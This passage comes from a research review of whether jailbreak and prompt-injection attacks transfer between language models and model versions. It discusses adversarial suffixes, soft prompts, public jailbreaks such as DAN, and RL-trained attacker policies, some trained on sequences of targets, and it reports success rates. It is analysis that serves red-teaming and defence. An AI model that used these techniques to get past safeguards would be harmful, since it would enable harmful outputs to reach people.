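| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by the properties | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The coefficients are in log-odds per standard deviation. For Qwen, a suffix push one standard deviation above average multiplies the odds of success by about 21 (e³·⁰⁵) when the other two properties are average. Suffix push was the strongest predictor for every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity was stronger. Orthogonal shift was less reliable, since it predicted more success on all four models by itself, but its effect reversed on two of them once the analysis included the other properties.

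Ball and colleagues found only a weak tendency for a suffix to work better on requests similar in meaning to the one it was optimised for. Similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation on every model, and almost none on Vicuna. Some suffixes failed on the request they had been optimised for but worked on others. This makes sense if a successful suffix mainly suppresses refusal, whatever the topic.

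These properties explain success better than they predict it. To measure a suffix's push, a researcher has to run the request and suffix through the model and read its activations, but reading the reply would be easier. The push is also close to the outcome itself, since a model whose activations move away from refusal will refuse less.

Ball and colleagues also tried changing the properties. When they altered the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings but fell below 1.4% at the two most extreme. In a much smaller test, rewarding orthogonal shift raised the success rate from 1.5% to 2.7% at best. Rewording requests to reduce their refusal connectivity also helped a little, though the correlation with success was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. The direction of these results supports the analysis, but the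 effects are small.

Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 worked more often on Qwen than suffixes found on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Similarity between the models can't explain this, because it is the same in both directions. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more aligned model, and it was also much harder to break with its own suffixes. A suffix may need a stronger effect to succeed on Llama 3.2, and that effect would be more than enough on Qwen. So the target's resistance matters as well as its similarity to the source, and safety training is a likely reason Llama 3.2 is more resistant. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, suffix push and refusal connectivity again predicted success. In the other direction, there were too few successes to find any pattern.

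### Attacks on the input and attacks on the representation

Image jailbreaks rarely transfer between vision-language models, which seems odd if shared representations help attacks to transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains this by distinguishing attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its activations directly.

Their argument starts with two simple networks that give the same output for every input. The first turns an input *x* into activations φ(*x*) and computes its output as *w* · φ(*x*), where *w* is a fixed list of weights. The second uses activations Q⁻¹φ(*x*) and weights Qᵀ*w*, where Q is a matrix that can be inverted. The matrices cancel, so the outputs are identical:

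(Qᵀ*w*) · (Q⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · φ(*x*)

Any change to the input therefore has exactly the same effect on both networks, but a change to the activations usually does not. If an attacker adds *d* to the activations, the first network's output changes by *w* · *d* and the second's by *w* · (Q*d*). If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and *d* is the best attack on the first network, the average size of its effect on the second is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions, typical of a model with 8 billion weights, this is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the opposite direction.

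Gupta and colleagues tested this on language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed straight into a model in place of text. The soft prompts could jailbreak the model they were optimised on, but almost never worked on independently developed models. They did work across 13 versions of one Llama model (the original and checkpoints from three fine-tuning runs). At the same layer, activations from any two of these versions pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. For independent models, the average similarity was below 0.05. The soft prompts varied a lot in strength between runs, which Gupta and colleagues say limits their conclusions about language models.

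*One Leak Away* (2025) also found that models related by fine-tuning share predictable weaknesses. It predicted with about 75% accuracy which jailbreaks would transfer from a Llama 2 chat model to a fine-tuned version, using only the original model's activations. The fine-tuned version had not been used to build the predictor.

These results fit with Angell's if we distinguish two meanings of "similar". Rotating all of a model's activations would leave the distances between prompts unchanged, so two models could have perfect nearest-neighbour similarity and still share no soft prompts. A soft prompt transfers only if the individual numbers mean the same thing in both models. Each model first processes a text jailbreak in its own way, so the jailbreak may transfer as long as the models treat the same texts as alike.

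According to Gupta and colleagues, pictures behave more like soft prompts than like text. In the vision-language models they studied, a component called a projector converts the processed picture into numbers the language model can use. Each model's projector does this differently. When the researchers bypassed the projector and optimised its output directly, the attacks transferred. Text suffixes also transferred between the same kind of models, but their success rates on other models ranged from 0 to 100%. A later version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, suggests that mismatched internal connections could serve as a natural defence against transfer.

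Attack text can therefore transfer between models, but it isn't guaranteed to. The two networks in the proof agree on every input, whereas real models agree closely on ordinary text but may differ widely on the strange strings that a suffix search produces. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) attributes the poor transfer of optimised attack sequences to overfitting, meaning that the sequences depend on details of the source model's weights. This would help explain why persona attacks written in ordinary language transfer better.

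### How far the explanations reach

Angell's and Ball's groups both studied open models that are now old, and the largest in Ball's study had only 13 billion parameters. Ball's group also used only one attack, GCG. Neither study shows how much representations or the refusal direction matter in attacks on today's leading models, whose developers have put much more work into safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check this, because both methods need access to activations that companies keep private.

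Larger models may represent text more alike as they learn from similar data. Gupta and colleagues warn that this could make even attacks on representations easier to transfer, and the tighter correlation that Angell's group found among larger models is consistent with this. But the newest closed models in the suffix tests mostly resisted strings from small open ones. More similar representations could make transfer easier while better safety training makes each target harder to break, so growing similarity alone doesn't predict whether more attacks will succeed.

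Neither study tested models with the filters that companies now place around them. Filters have their own training and representations, so a source model that closely resembles the main model may be a poor guide to which attacks will work on the whole system. Angell and colleagues recommend such filters because they doubt that training a model to refuse can remove weaknesses that come from how it represents text.

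## Do old attacks still work after a model is updated or replaced?

A new version of a model often has more in common with its predecessor than with any competitor's model. If similar models share weaknesses, old attacks should have a good chance of working on the new version. But developers study known jailbreaks and train their next models to refuse them. Which effect is stronger depends partly on what the developer changes.

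### Three kinds of change

A developer can change just a filter, retrain the model under the same name, or replace it with a new generation. A new generation usually involves a new round of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Outsiders can't always tell which has happened. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) compared successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models and noted that OpenAI made some changes without notifying users.

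A new filter doesn't alter the model behind it, so an old attack that the filter misses should work as before. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five suffix attacks on three open models. One added filter cut the average attack success rate from 53% to 36%, and another cut it to almost zero. But a filter that stops old attacks may not stop new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters and found that one scored 57.2 percentage points worse on unseen attack prompts than on public ones.

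The other two changes alter the model itself. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared repeating a model's safety training with repeating its pretraining. They pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of text, then ran the same safety training on each of the 75 models two separate times, changing only the order of the examples. They tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each of the 150 finished models and recorded how often each model failed to refuse.

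| How the second model differs from the first | Correlation between the two models' results | Prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on the first model and also did so on the second | Success of the first model's strongest tenth of prompts on the second, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training repeated | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| New pretraining run on the same text | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
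| New pretraining run on different text | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

Repeating a model's safety training hardly changed its pattern of weaknesses, but a new pretraining run changed it noticeably, even on identical text. Of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs after repeated safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Yet the strongest prompts lost only about 7% of their success. An attacker with several strong jailbreaks would probably still have one that worked, though perhaps not the one that used to work best.

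These models had at most 1 billion weights, and real updates change a model more than these did. A company that retrains a model often adds examples of recent jailbreaks, whereas Chang and colleagues only reordered the same examples. Their automated judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which they corrected to 28% after checking a sample by hand.

Retraining aimed at a particular kind of attack can have a much larger effect. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to obstruct suffix searches, none of the suffixes optimised on the original models worked on the new versions. In the main tests, the same attack method had succeeded on 38% to 89% of requests to the original models.

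This defence steers attackers towards suffixes that contain marker tokens, and Du and colleagues don't count a jailbreak as successful if its suffix contains one. Attacks run directly on the defended models produced 124 harmful replies from 1,500 attempts, or about 8%, but 109 of those replies came from suffixes with markers, so the reported ASR is 1%. Suffixes from the original models had no markers, so this rule doesn't explain why they failed. The defence covers only suffixes found by repeated search, and Du and colleagues say jailbreaks that rely on a prompt's meaning are outside its scope.

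### Public jailbreaks on early versions of ChatGPT

In 2023, people shared jailbreak prompts for ChatGPT on Reddit, Discord and dedicated websites. *Do Anything Now* (Shen et al., 2023) tested 55 of these prompts on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and 15 of them had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%. On the November version, about 71% of the prompts had an ASR below 10%, though a few still exceeded 80%.

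*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) compared the same versions of GPT-3.5 and found a smaller decline for handwritten jailbreaks, from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. An automated method that wrote new prompts for each version stayed above 80% throughout, so OpenAI's changes had weakened many of the old prompts without stopping a method that could write new ones. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) tested successive handwritten versions of one popular prompt and found that the newest succeeded in all 200 attempts, while older ones did worse. The paper attributes the difference to OpenAI learning to recognise and block certain patterns.

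A jailbreak can lose much of its effect on one updated model but little on another from the same company. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, tried one public jailbreak on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The share of sensitive questions answered fell from 78% to 31% on GPT-4, but only from 100% to 96% on GPT-3.5.

A provider can also replace a model without changing the product name. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated a set of attacks every two weeks, and on GPT-3.5 all but one of them began to succeed less often on 16 February 2024. According to Liu and colleagues, that was the day OpenAI switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from its June 2023 model to a January 2024 one. The name "gpt-4" still referred to a June 2023 model, and attack results on that model were more stable.

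Other cases are harder to interpret. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) reports that some attacks on Google's Gemini Pro worked on 14 February 2024 but not a week later, when Gemini also refused some harmless requests. The first test used the developer interface and the second used the public website, so different safeguards on the two services may explain the change.

### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) reports a more systematic test on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. An evolutionary search altered and recombined attacks, keeping the highest-scoring one for each combination of strategy, text encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran the search three times on each generation, with about 10,000 attempts per run, then replayed the stored attacks on the other three generations.

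The judge was a language model with 8 billion weights. In the corrected version of the study, from November 2026, an attack counts as successful only if the judge classifies the reply as both harmful and not a refusal. The table gives results for unaltered requests and for attacks evolved on the same model.

| Model | Plain requests: harmful replies | Evolved attacks: harmful replies | Evolved attacks: all non-refusals |
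|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

The attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they had evolved on, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time when replayed on the others. Gemma 4 was the most resistant to replayed attacks, with success rates of 1.4% to 2.8%. Replayed attacks may have been no better than plain requests. On Gemma 3, they succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, compared with 11.3% for plain requests. This comparison is rough because the attacks and the plain requests probably had different mixes of topics.

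The percentages include stored attacks that never worked on the original generation, so they don't directly measure the share of successful attacks that carried over. Of the attacks evolved on Gemma 3, 33.7% worked on Gemma 3 and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4.

The first version of the study counted every non-refusal as a success, and so reported that 44% to 46% of replayed attacks worked on Gemma 3. Most of these replies addressed the request without giving harmful help, or failed to address it. Counting them overstated harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16, but success on the original generation by a factor of only 2 to 3. An old attack can therefore still prevent refusals after it has stopped producing harmful replies. Chang and colleagues also count non-refusals as successes, so their results may overstate transfer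 too.

Mitra also withdrew the claim that the differences between generations were statistically significant. Gemma 3 was more vulnerable in each of its three runs than Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 was in any run. But comparing two models with three runs each gives only six results, which can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Two of those splits completely separate the high results from the low ones, so the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The first version reported values near 0.03 because of a programming error.

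The judge is another weakness. A larger model checked 52 replies and agreed with 34 of the 46 that the first judge had labelled harmful. Kappa for harmfulness was only 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the items have the same label, as they did here, but the disagreement still matters because a search that tries to maximise a judge's score tends to keep replies that the judge wrongly calls harmful. This could inflate success on the original generation and make the drop on other generations look larger than it was.

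### A DeepSeek jailbreak that still worked

By contrast, FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in May 2026 that an old jailbreak worked unchanged on a newer model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every plain request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. The researchers then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It had a 100% success rate in every domain and took about 15 minutes of effort.

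Two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model also did nearly as well as usual on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, so the attacks didn't achieve compliance by making it less capable. The published account omits the number of requests and how the researchers judged success, but errors in judging are unlikely to explain a change from total refusal to total compliance.

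The most obvious difference from the Gemma study is the choice of attacks. Struppek and colleagues tried one jailbreak that people had shared because it worked, while Mitra replayed everything the search had stored, including attacks that had failed on their original model. The average attack in a large collection can transfer badly even if the best one transfers well, and an attacker needs only the best one. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the small models they trained, where the strongest prompts kept most of their success after a new pretraining run.

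The attacks also differed in kind. The DeepSeek jailbreak uses a pretext in ordinary language and works with many requests. Mitra's search had to fill a grid in which five of the six encoding options disguised the text. Angell and colleagues found that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. Mitra also replayed each attack only once, with settings that removed the randomness from the models' replies, so the study would miss attacks that succeed only on some attempts.

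Developers' responses may matter just as much. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes DeepSeek made to the model's safeguards failed to address this public jailbreak. DeepSeek can fix its next model, but it can't patch copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

By contrast, public attack templates rarely worked on two of Anthropic's models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) combined 7,826 harmful requests with six standard ways of disguising or reframing them. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). The templates included the style of role-play that had worked so well on ChatGPT in 2023.

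None of these studies can separate the effects of attack type, selection and the developer's response. Doing so would require replaying the same well-known jailbreaks on successive models from several developers.

### When the newer version is weaker

Newer models tend to resist published attacks better. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell with later releases, especially within a family. One possible reason is that newer models were trained on the test requests. *SoK* (2026), a review with its own experiments, tested this by fine-tuning older models on such data. Their attack success rate (ASR) fell by an average of 27.9% on a standard benchmark and 26.1% on new requests, but they remained much weaker than the latest models. *SoK* therefore attributes most of the improvement to better safety training and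 testing. Even so, two fairly recent models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, had an ASR of 63%.

The trend has many exceptions. *PandaGuard* (2025) found no consistent improvement with release date, and some Qwen3 models did worse than the older Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues found that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than its January 2024 successor. The 8-billion-parameter instruction-following version of Llama 3 was weaker than its Llama 2 predecessor against one of three automated attacks, but stronger against the other two.

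Greater ability can make a model more vulnerable. *JailMeter* found that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on small models because those models couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak and gave irrelevant answers. A more capable successor may understand the same attack well enough to comply. This may be one reason for Gemma 3's poor results, since each Gemma model in the study was larger than the last. Mitra suggests another reason, that adding image processing disrupted Gemma 3's safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the safest of the four, so any such problem was avoidable.

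The Gemma results also varied by topic. Success on cybercrime requests fell from 83.3% on Gemma 3 to 1.9% on Gemma 4, while success on misinformation requests fell only from 79.6% to 52.8%.

Franco found a similar reversal in Anthropic's more recent models. The table shows success rates for two automated attacks on the same 7,826 requests. Tree search revises its prompts in response to the target's replies, while the persuasion attack rewords each request once, without feedback. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was.

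| Model | Tree search | Persuasion | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Fable 5 was more resistant than Opus 4.8, but the next release, Fable 5.1, was the least resistant of the three. Part of the difference between the two Fable models comes from empty responses, which Fable 5 gave to 44% of the prompts and Fable 5.1 to 24%. Among prompts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at fairly similar rates on Fable 5 (9.7%) and Fable 5.1 (12.1%), but persuasion succeeded far more often on Fable 5.1 (9.5%) than on Fable 5 (0.7%).

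This comparison has a serious flaw because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. If that model wrote more persuasive prompts, the attacker, not the target, caused some of the apparent regression. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size, and notes that rerunning the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question. A stronger attacker can't easily explain why tree search's success rate on requests involving child safety fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1.

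## Does an attacker trained in advance work on models it has never met?

When an attack text stops working, a trained attacker policy can write others. A policy that learned in training to exploit weaknesses many models share could break a new model on the day of its release, but one that learned only the quirks of a single model would need more training first.

### How a language model learns to attack

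Researchers usually train a small open model as the attacker, using reinforcement learning. The attacker reads a harmful request and writes several prompts meant to make a target model comply. The target replies, a judge scores the replies, and the training program adjusts the attacker's weights to make it more likely to write the kinds of prompt that scored well. The target's weights usually stay fixed.

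A popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same request with one another. It gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the attacker writes eight prompts for one request, of which two succeed (score 1) and six fail (score 0). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes prompts like the successes more likely and prompts like the failures less likely.

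If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. When each attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding, the chance that a group of K attempts includes both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 83% if *s* is 20%, but 0.8% if *s* is 0.1%. An attacker can therefore learn quickly from a weak target, but can learn almost nothing from a strong one.

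The attacker is scored only on its training target, just as a suffix search is scored only on its source models. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, which could be a weakness that most models share, a quirk of this target or a repeated mistake by the judge. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) warns that a policy trained this way can depend heavily on its target. Its attacker, trained against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, transferred well to a Qwen model but less well to a Llama model. Training against a mixture of targets produced a more general attacker.

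Training can also make an attacker repetitive, because GRPO rewards whatever already works and does not reward trying something different. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) found that its attackers settled on a few ways of framing a request. Adding a reward for randomness varied the wording more than the underlying strategy, and cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%.

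A repetitive attacker should be easier to defend against. *MAGIC* (2026) trained an attacker that did much better than its untrained version against models from several families. But it had almost no advantage over the untrained version, and sometimes did slightly worse, against a model that had trained alongside it and learned to resist its prompts.

### Three attackers on seen and unseen models

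The clearest test of transfer is to train an attacker on one model, freeze it and try it on others. Three studies that resemble this test measured different things. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, except for the trained version of Jailbreak-Zero, which wrote its own requests for each category of harm.

| Attacker | Training target | Budget on the tested model | Success on training target | Success on other models |
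|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, single message | GPT-4.1 | 1 message | 79.5% | 61.0% to 68.5% on three small open models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, conversation | GPT-4.1 | Up to 5 messages | 91.0% | 82.0% to 88.5% on the same three |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Weakened copies of one model, not clearly named | Up to 5 attempts | Unknown | 36.0% to 89.5% on eight models, which may include the training target |
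| Jailbreak-Zero, trained | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 text, which must succeed 5 times out of 5 | 56.2% of texts | Not reported |
| Jailbreak-Zero, untrained | None, but two Llama models screened the texts | 30 texts | 83% on one of the screening models | 99.5% on GPT-4o, 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0% to 23% on GPT-5 |

We can calculate the drop from seen to unseen models only for the Microsoft study. The drop was 11 to 18.5 percentage points for the attacker that sends a single message, and 2.5 to 9 points for the one that holds a conversation. On a second set of requests, from the same benchmark as the training requests, the conversational attacker did about as well on the unseen models as on GPT-4.1.

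The conversational attacker reads each reply before writing its next message, so it can adjust to a new target even though its weights no longer change. This may be why its success rate fell less. But some attackers transfer well without this feedback. *SEMA* (2026) trained an attacker to write a whole conversation without seeing the target's replies. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this attacker on the same three open models, it succeeded on 71.5% to 79.5% of HarmBench requests.

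These small drops probably understate how much the attacker loses on a new model. GPT-4.1 was chosen because it was a relatively strong target, while the three unseen models have no more than about 9 billion weights. The attacker could lose much of its skill on an unfamiliar model and still score well because that model is easier to break. It would be better to compare it with an attacker trained on each unseen model, but the study doesn't include one.

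The study does show that training improved the attacker's success against the target it used, GPT-4.1. With the same instructions and the same number of messages, the attacker succeeded on 60.0% of HarmBench requests before training and 91.0% after. A version of the same model with its refusals removed succeeded on 55.0%, so making the model comply was no substitute for training it to attack.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, dealt differently with the problem of a target that refuses every attack. They first trained their attacker to imitate known jailbreaks, then rewarded it for staying on topic and varying its prompts. Finally, they trained it against three weakened copies of a target, from weakest to strongest. When they trained it against the original target instead, it succeeded too rarely to improve steadily.

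The finished attacker succeeded on 89.5% of requests on Vicuna-7B, 62.0% on GPT-4o and 36.0% on Claude 3.5, with up to five attempts. It beat earlier methods on all eight models. But we don't know which model it trained on, so we can't tell how much less effective it was on the others.

In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the finished attacker a little more on Llama 2 7B. Its success rate rose by 3.8% on that model and also on Qwen 2.5 and Vicuna by unspecified amounts, but fell by 4.3% on Llama 3 8B. They conclude that models have specific weaknesses, but the changes are too small to show much. If the test used 200 requests, a success rate near 58% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

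The most impressive figures in the table came from an attacker with no attack training. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) asked Google's open model Gemma 3 27B to write 1,000 different prompts for each request. They sent each prompt five times to each of two small Llama models, for a total of 10,000 replies per request, and kept the 30 prompts that worked most often. At least one of the 30 worked on GPT-4o for 99.5% of requests and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 96.0%.

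This is still transfer, because the screening used only the Llama models, but it is the transfer of a selection of fixed texts. The attack's success also depended heavily on which model wrote the prompts. When the older Vicuna 13B wrote them, the success rate fell to 82.0% on GPT-4o and 30.5% on Claude 3.5.

The same procedure did much worse on some later models. Its success rate was 56.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 14.0% and 23.0% on GPT-5 at its two lowest reasoning settings. At GPT-5's medium setting, the success rate was zero, but the service rejected most prompts with an error before the model replied. Hu and colleagues suspect a separate filter blocked them, so the zero is weak evidence about the model itself.

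Hu's group also trained a version of the attacker, using preference optimisation to favour prompts that had worked on Llama 3.1 8B. This raised the share of successful prompts on that model from 21.1% to 56.2%. They trained it on nine categories of harm, and it also improved on five others by a factor of two to four. With more than 3,000 training examples per category, it began to do worse on the five new categories, a sign that it was fitting the original nine too closely.

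The trained attacker transferred to new topics, but the paper doesn't report whether it transferred to new models. In a later experiment, Hu's group repeatedly trained the Llama target to refuse the attacker's prompts, and the attacker remained fairly successful. But they also retrained the attacker after each round, so the experiment measures how well the attacker adapts, not how long an old attacker stays useful.

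### Ten targets without a transfer test

Testing an attacker on many models does not by itself show that it transfers. *Metis* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 89.2% on ten models, from 76.0% on OpenAI's o1 to 100% on xAI's Grok-3. The paper describes its method as learning an attack policy, but the method doesn't train any weights. An existing model, DeepSeek-R1, writes a message, and GPT-4o scores the target's reply and suggests improvements. DeepSeek-R1 then tries again, for up to five turns.

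Each attack starts from scratch, using nothing learned from earlier targets. The ten results therefore show that the same procedure can adapt to many models, but not that an attacker prepared on one model works on another.

The feedback was important on some targets. When Zhou and colleagues removed GPT-4o's detailed suggestions, success fell from 86% to 46% on Claude 3.7, but only from 88% to 86% on Llama 3 8B. Some knowledge does carry over. Every attack begins with a list of known approaches, and removing that list cut success on Claude 3.7 to 60%.

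Zhou's group also found that the strategies for the same request differed between targets, and took this as evidence that the attacker tailored them to each target. They would need to compare repeated attacks on the same target to rule out randomness. Another weakness of the success rates is that GPT-4o both guided the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded. Its judgments agreed with those of human experts 76.8% of the time.

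### Newer models and a sequence of targets

The best evidence on recent models concerns prompt injection (hidden instructions to AI agents), not jailbreaks. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker with only 4 billion weights. The attacker never succeeded when trained directly against either of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, so it did not learn.

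Yin and colleagues then trained the attacker on a sequence of targets, from an older OpenAI model to Luna and finally to the more resistant Terra. It succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 93.8% of test cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra. The sequence worked because of transfer. At each stage, the attacker already succeeded occasionally on the next model and could learn from those successes. When they left out Luna, the attacker reached only 1.6% on Terra.

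The next step was to freeze the attacker and test it on six models it had not trained on. One of them, a Qwen model, had extra training against prompt injection. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts made the agent carry out the hidden instruction. The attacker trained only on the GitHub tasks, so the other two columns are a stricter test.

| Tested model | GitHub tasks (used in training) | Daily-life tasks | Shopping tasks | All tasks |
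|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (last training target) | 58.3% | 45.0% | 31.7% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 80.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 46.7% | 35.5% | 25.0% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 43.9% | 20.5% | 2.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 25.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 94.4% | 97.0% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with added defence | 80.0% | 97.5% | 82.8% | 87.1% |

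Before training, the attacker failed on five of the six unseen models and succeeded in 0.2% of cases on the sixth. A standard handwritten injection also failed on five of the six. So nearly all of the attacker's ability to break these models came from training on other models. By contrast, fixed strings that Hofer and colleagues optimised on a small Qwen model almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two experiments used different targets and budgets, but they suggest that a policy trained on strong models can transfer much better than a string optimised on a weak one.

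Transfer was less reliable when both the model and the type of task were new. On GPT-6-Luna, the success rate fell from 80.0% on GitHub tasks to 15.0% on shopping tasks, and on GLM-5.3-flash it fell from 43.9% to 2.8%. None of the six models came from Anthropic, and the results may not apply to jailbreaks. Still, they show that trained attackers can work on models that are neither old nor weakly defended.

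Yin's group also compared the transferred attacker with one trained further on the target model, which the Microsoft study did not do. They continued training the attacker on one of the unseen models, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, and its success rate against that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. On shopping tasks, which neither round of training included, it rose from 25.0% to 74.4%. The transferred attacker was therefore a real threat to the new model, but it succeeded less than half as often as the attacker trained further on that model.

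Most of what the attacker learned about Muse-Spark-1.2 also applied to the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta reported was better at resisting prompt injection. Without more training, the attacker trained on version 1.2 succeeded in 73.9% of cases against version 1.3, compared with 22.0% for the attacker trained on neither version. An attacker trained on a developer's current model may therefore remain useful against its successor, even when the successor has better defences.

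Model developers may have stronger attackers. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* describes GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to carry out prompt injections against several defending models. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses in its models before releasing them and has kept it private, so outsiders can't measure how well it transfers to other companies' models.

### Does a harder training target make a better attacker?

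A target with few weaknesses might force an attacker to learn better strategies. *TROJail* (2025) trained attackers on different models and tested each on models it had not seen. The attackers trained on the two more resistant models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, averaged success rates of 82.2% and 84.6%, while those trained on easier models averaged 72.9% and 55.9%.

Part of that difference may come from how the averages are calculated. If each attacker is tested on every model except the one it trained on, an attacker trained on a resistant model is tested on an easier set. To avoid this problem, we would need to compare attackers on the same unseen model.

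Hu's group has data of this kind for fixed texts. They collected prompts that had worked on each of five open models and tried them on the other four. Prompts from Llama 3 8B, the most resistant model, worked on the others 81% to 87% of the time, while prompts from three of those models worked on Llama only 61% to 63% of the time. The gap arose because Llama was a harder target, not because a resistant source produces better attacks. When the target was Mistral 24B, prompts from all four other models, including Llama, succeeded at almost the same rate, between 84.5% and 87.5%.

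These were fixed texts, so a trained attacker might benefit more from a resistant target. In Yin's experiment, the last stage of training, on Terra, also raised the attacker's success rate on the easier Luna from 87.5% to 93.8%. Some of this gain may come from training longer rather than from training on a harder target. A target can also be too hard, as the failed attempts to train directly on Luna and Terra show.

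### An algorithm that works on a new model

The AI agents in *Claudini* improved attack algorithms instead of training an attacker. They began with code for more than 30 earlier suffix-search methods, including GCG, and a record of how well each had performed. An agent would write a new version, test it with a fixed amount of compute, study the result and try again.

In the main task, the algorithm had to find a string that made a small open model output ten randomly chosen tokens, with no harmful requests involved. Claude Opus 4.6 ran 100 experiments on this task, moving from a Qwen model to a Llama 2 model and then to a Gemma model as progress slowed. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so a good result had to come from a better search.

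*Claudini* then tested the best algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. The attack had to make the model output a specific word instead of following the user's instruction. The best algorithm succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier automated method succeeded in 82%, even with carefully tuned settings.

The algorithm computed gradients on Meta-SecAlign-70B itself and searched for new strings on that model, so this is not zero-shot transfer of an attack text. It needs white-box access, so an attacker who could only send prompts to a closed model could not run it. The result matters more to developers who publish their weights and to anyone testing a defence with full access, because a defence that survives today's search algorithms may fail against a better one that an agent writes next month.

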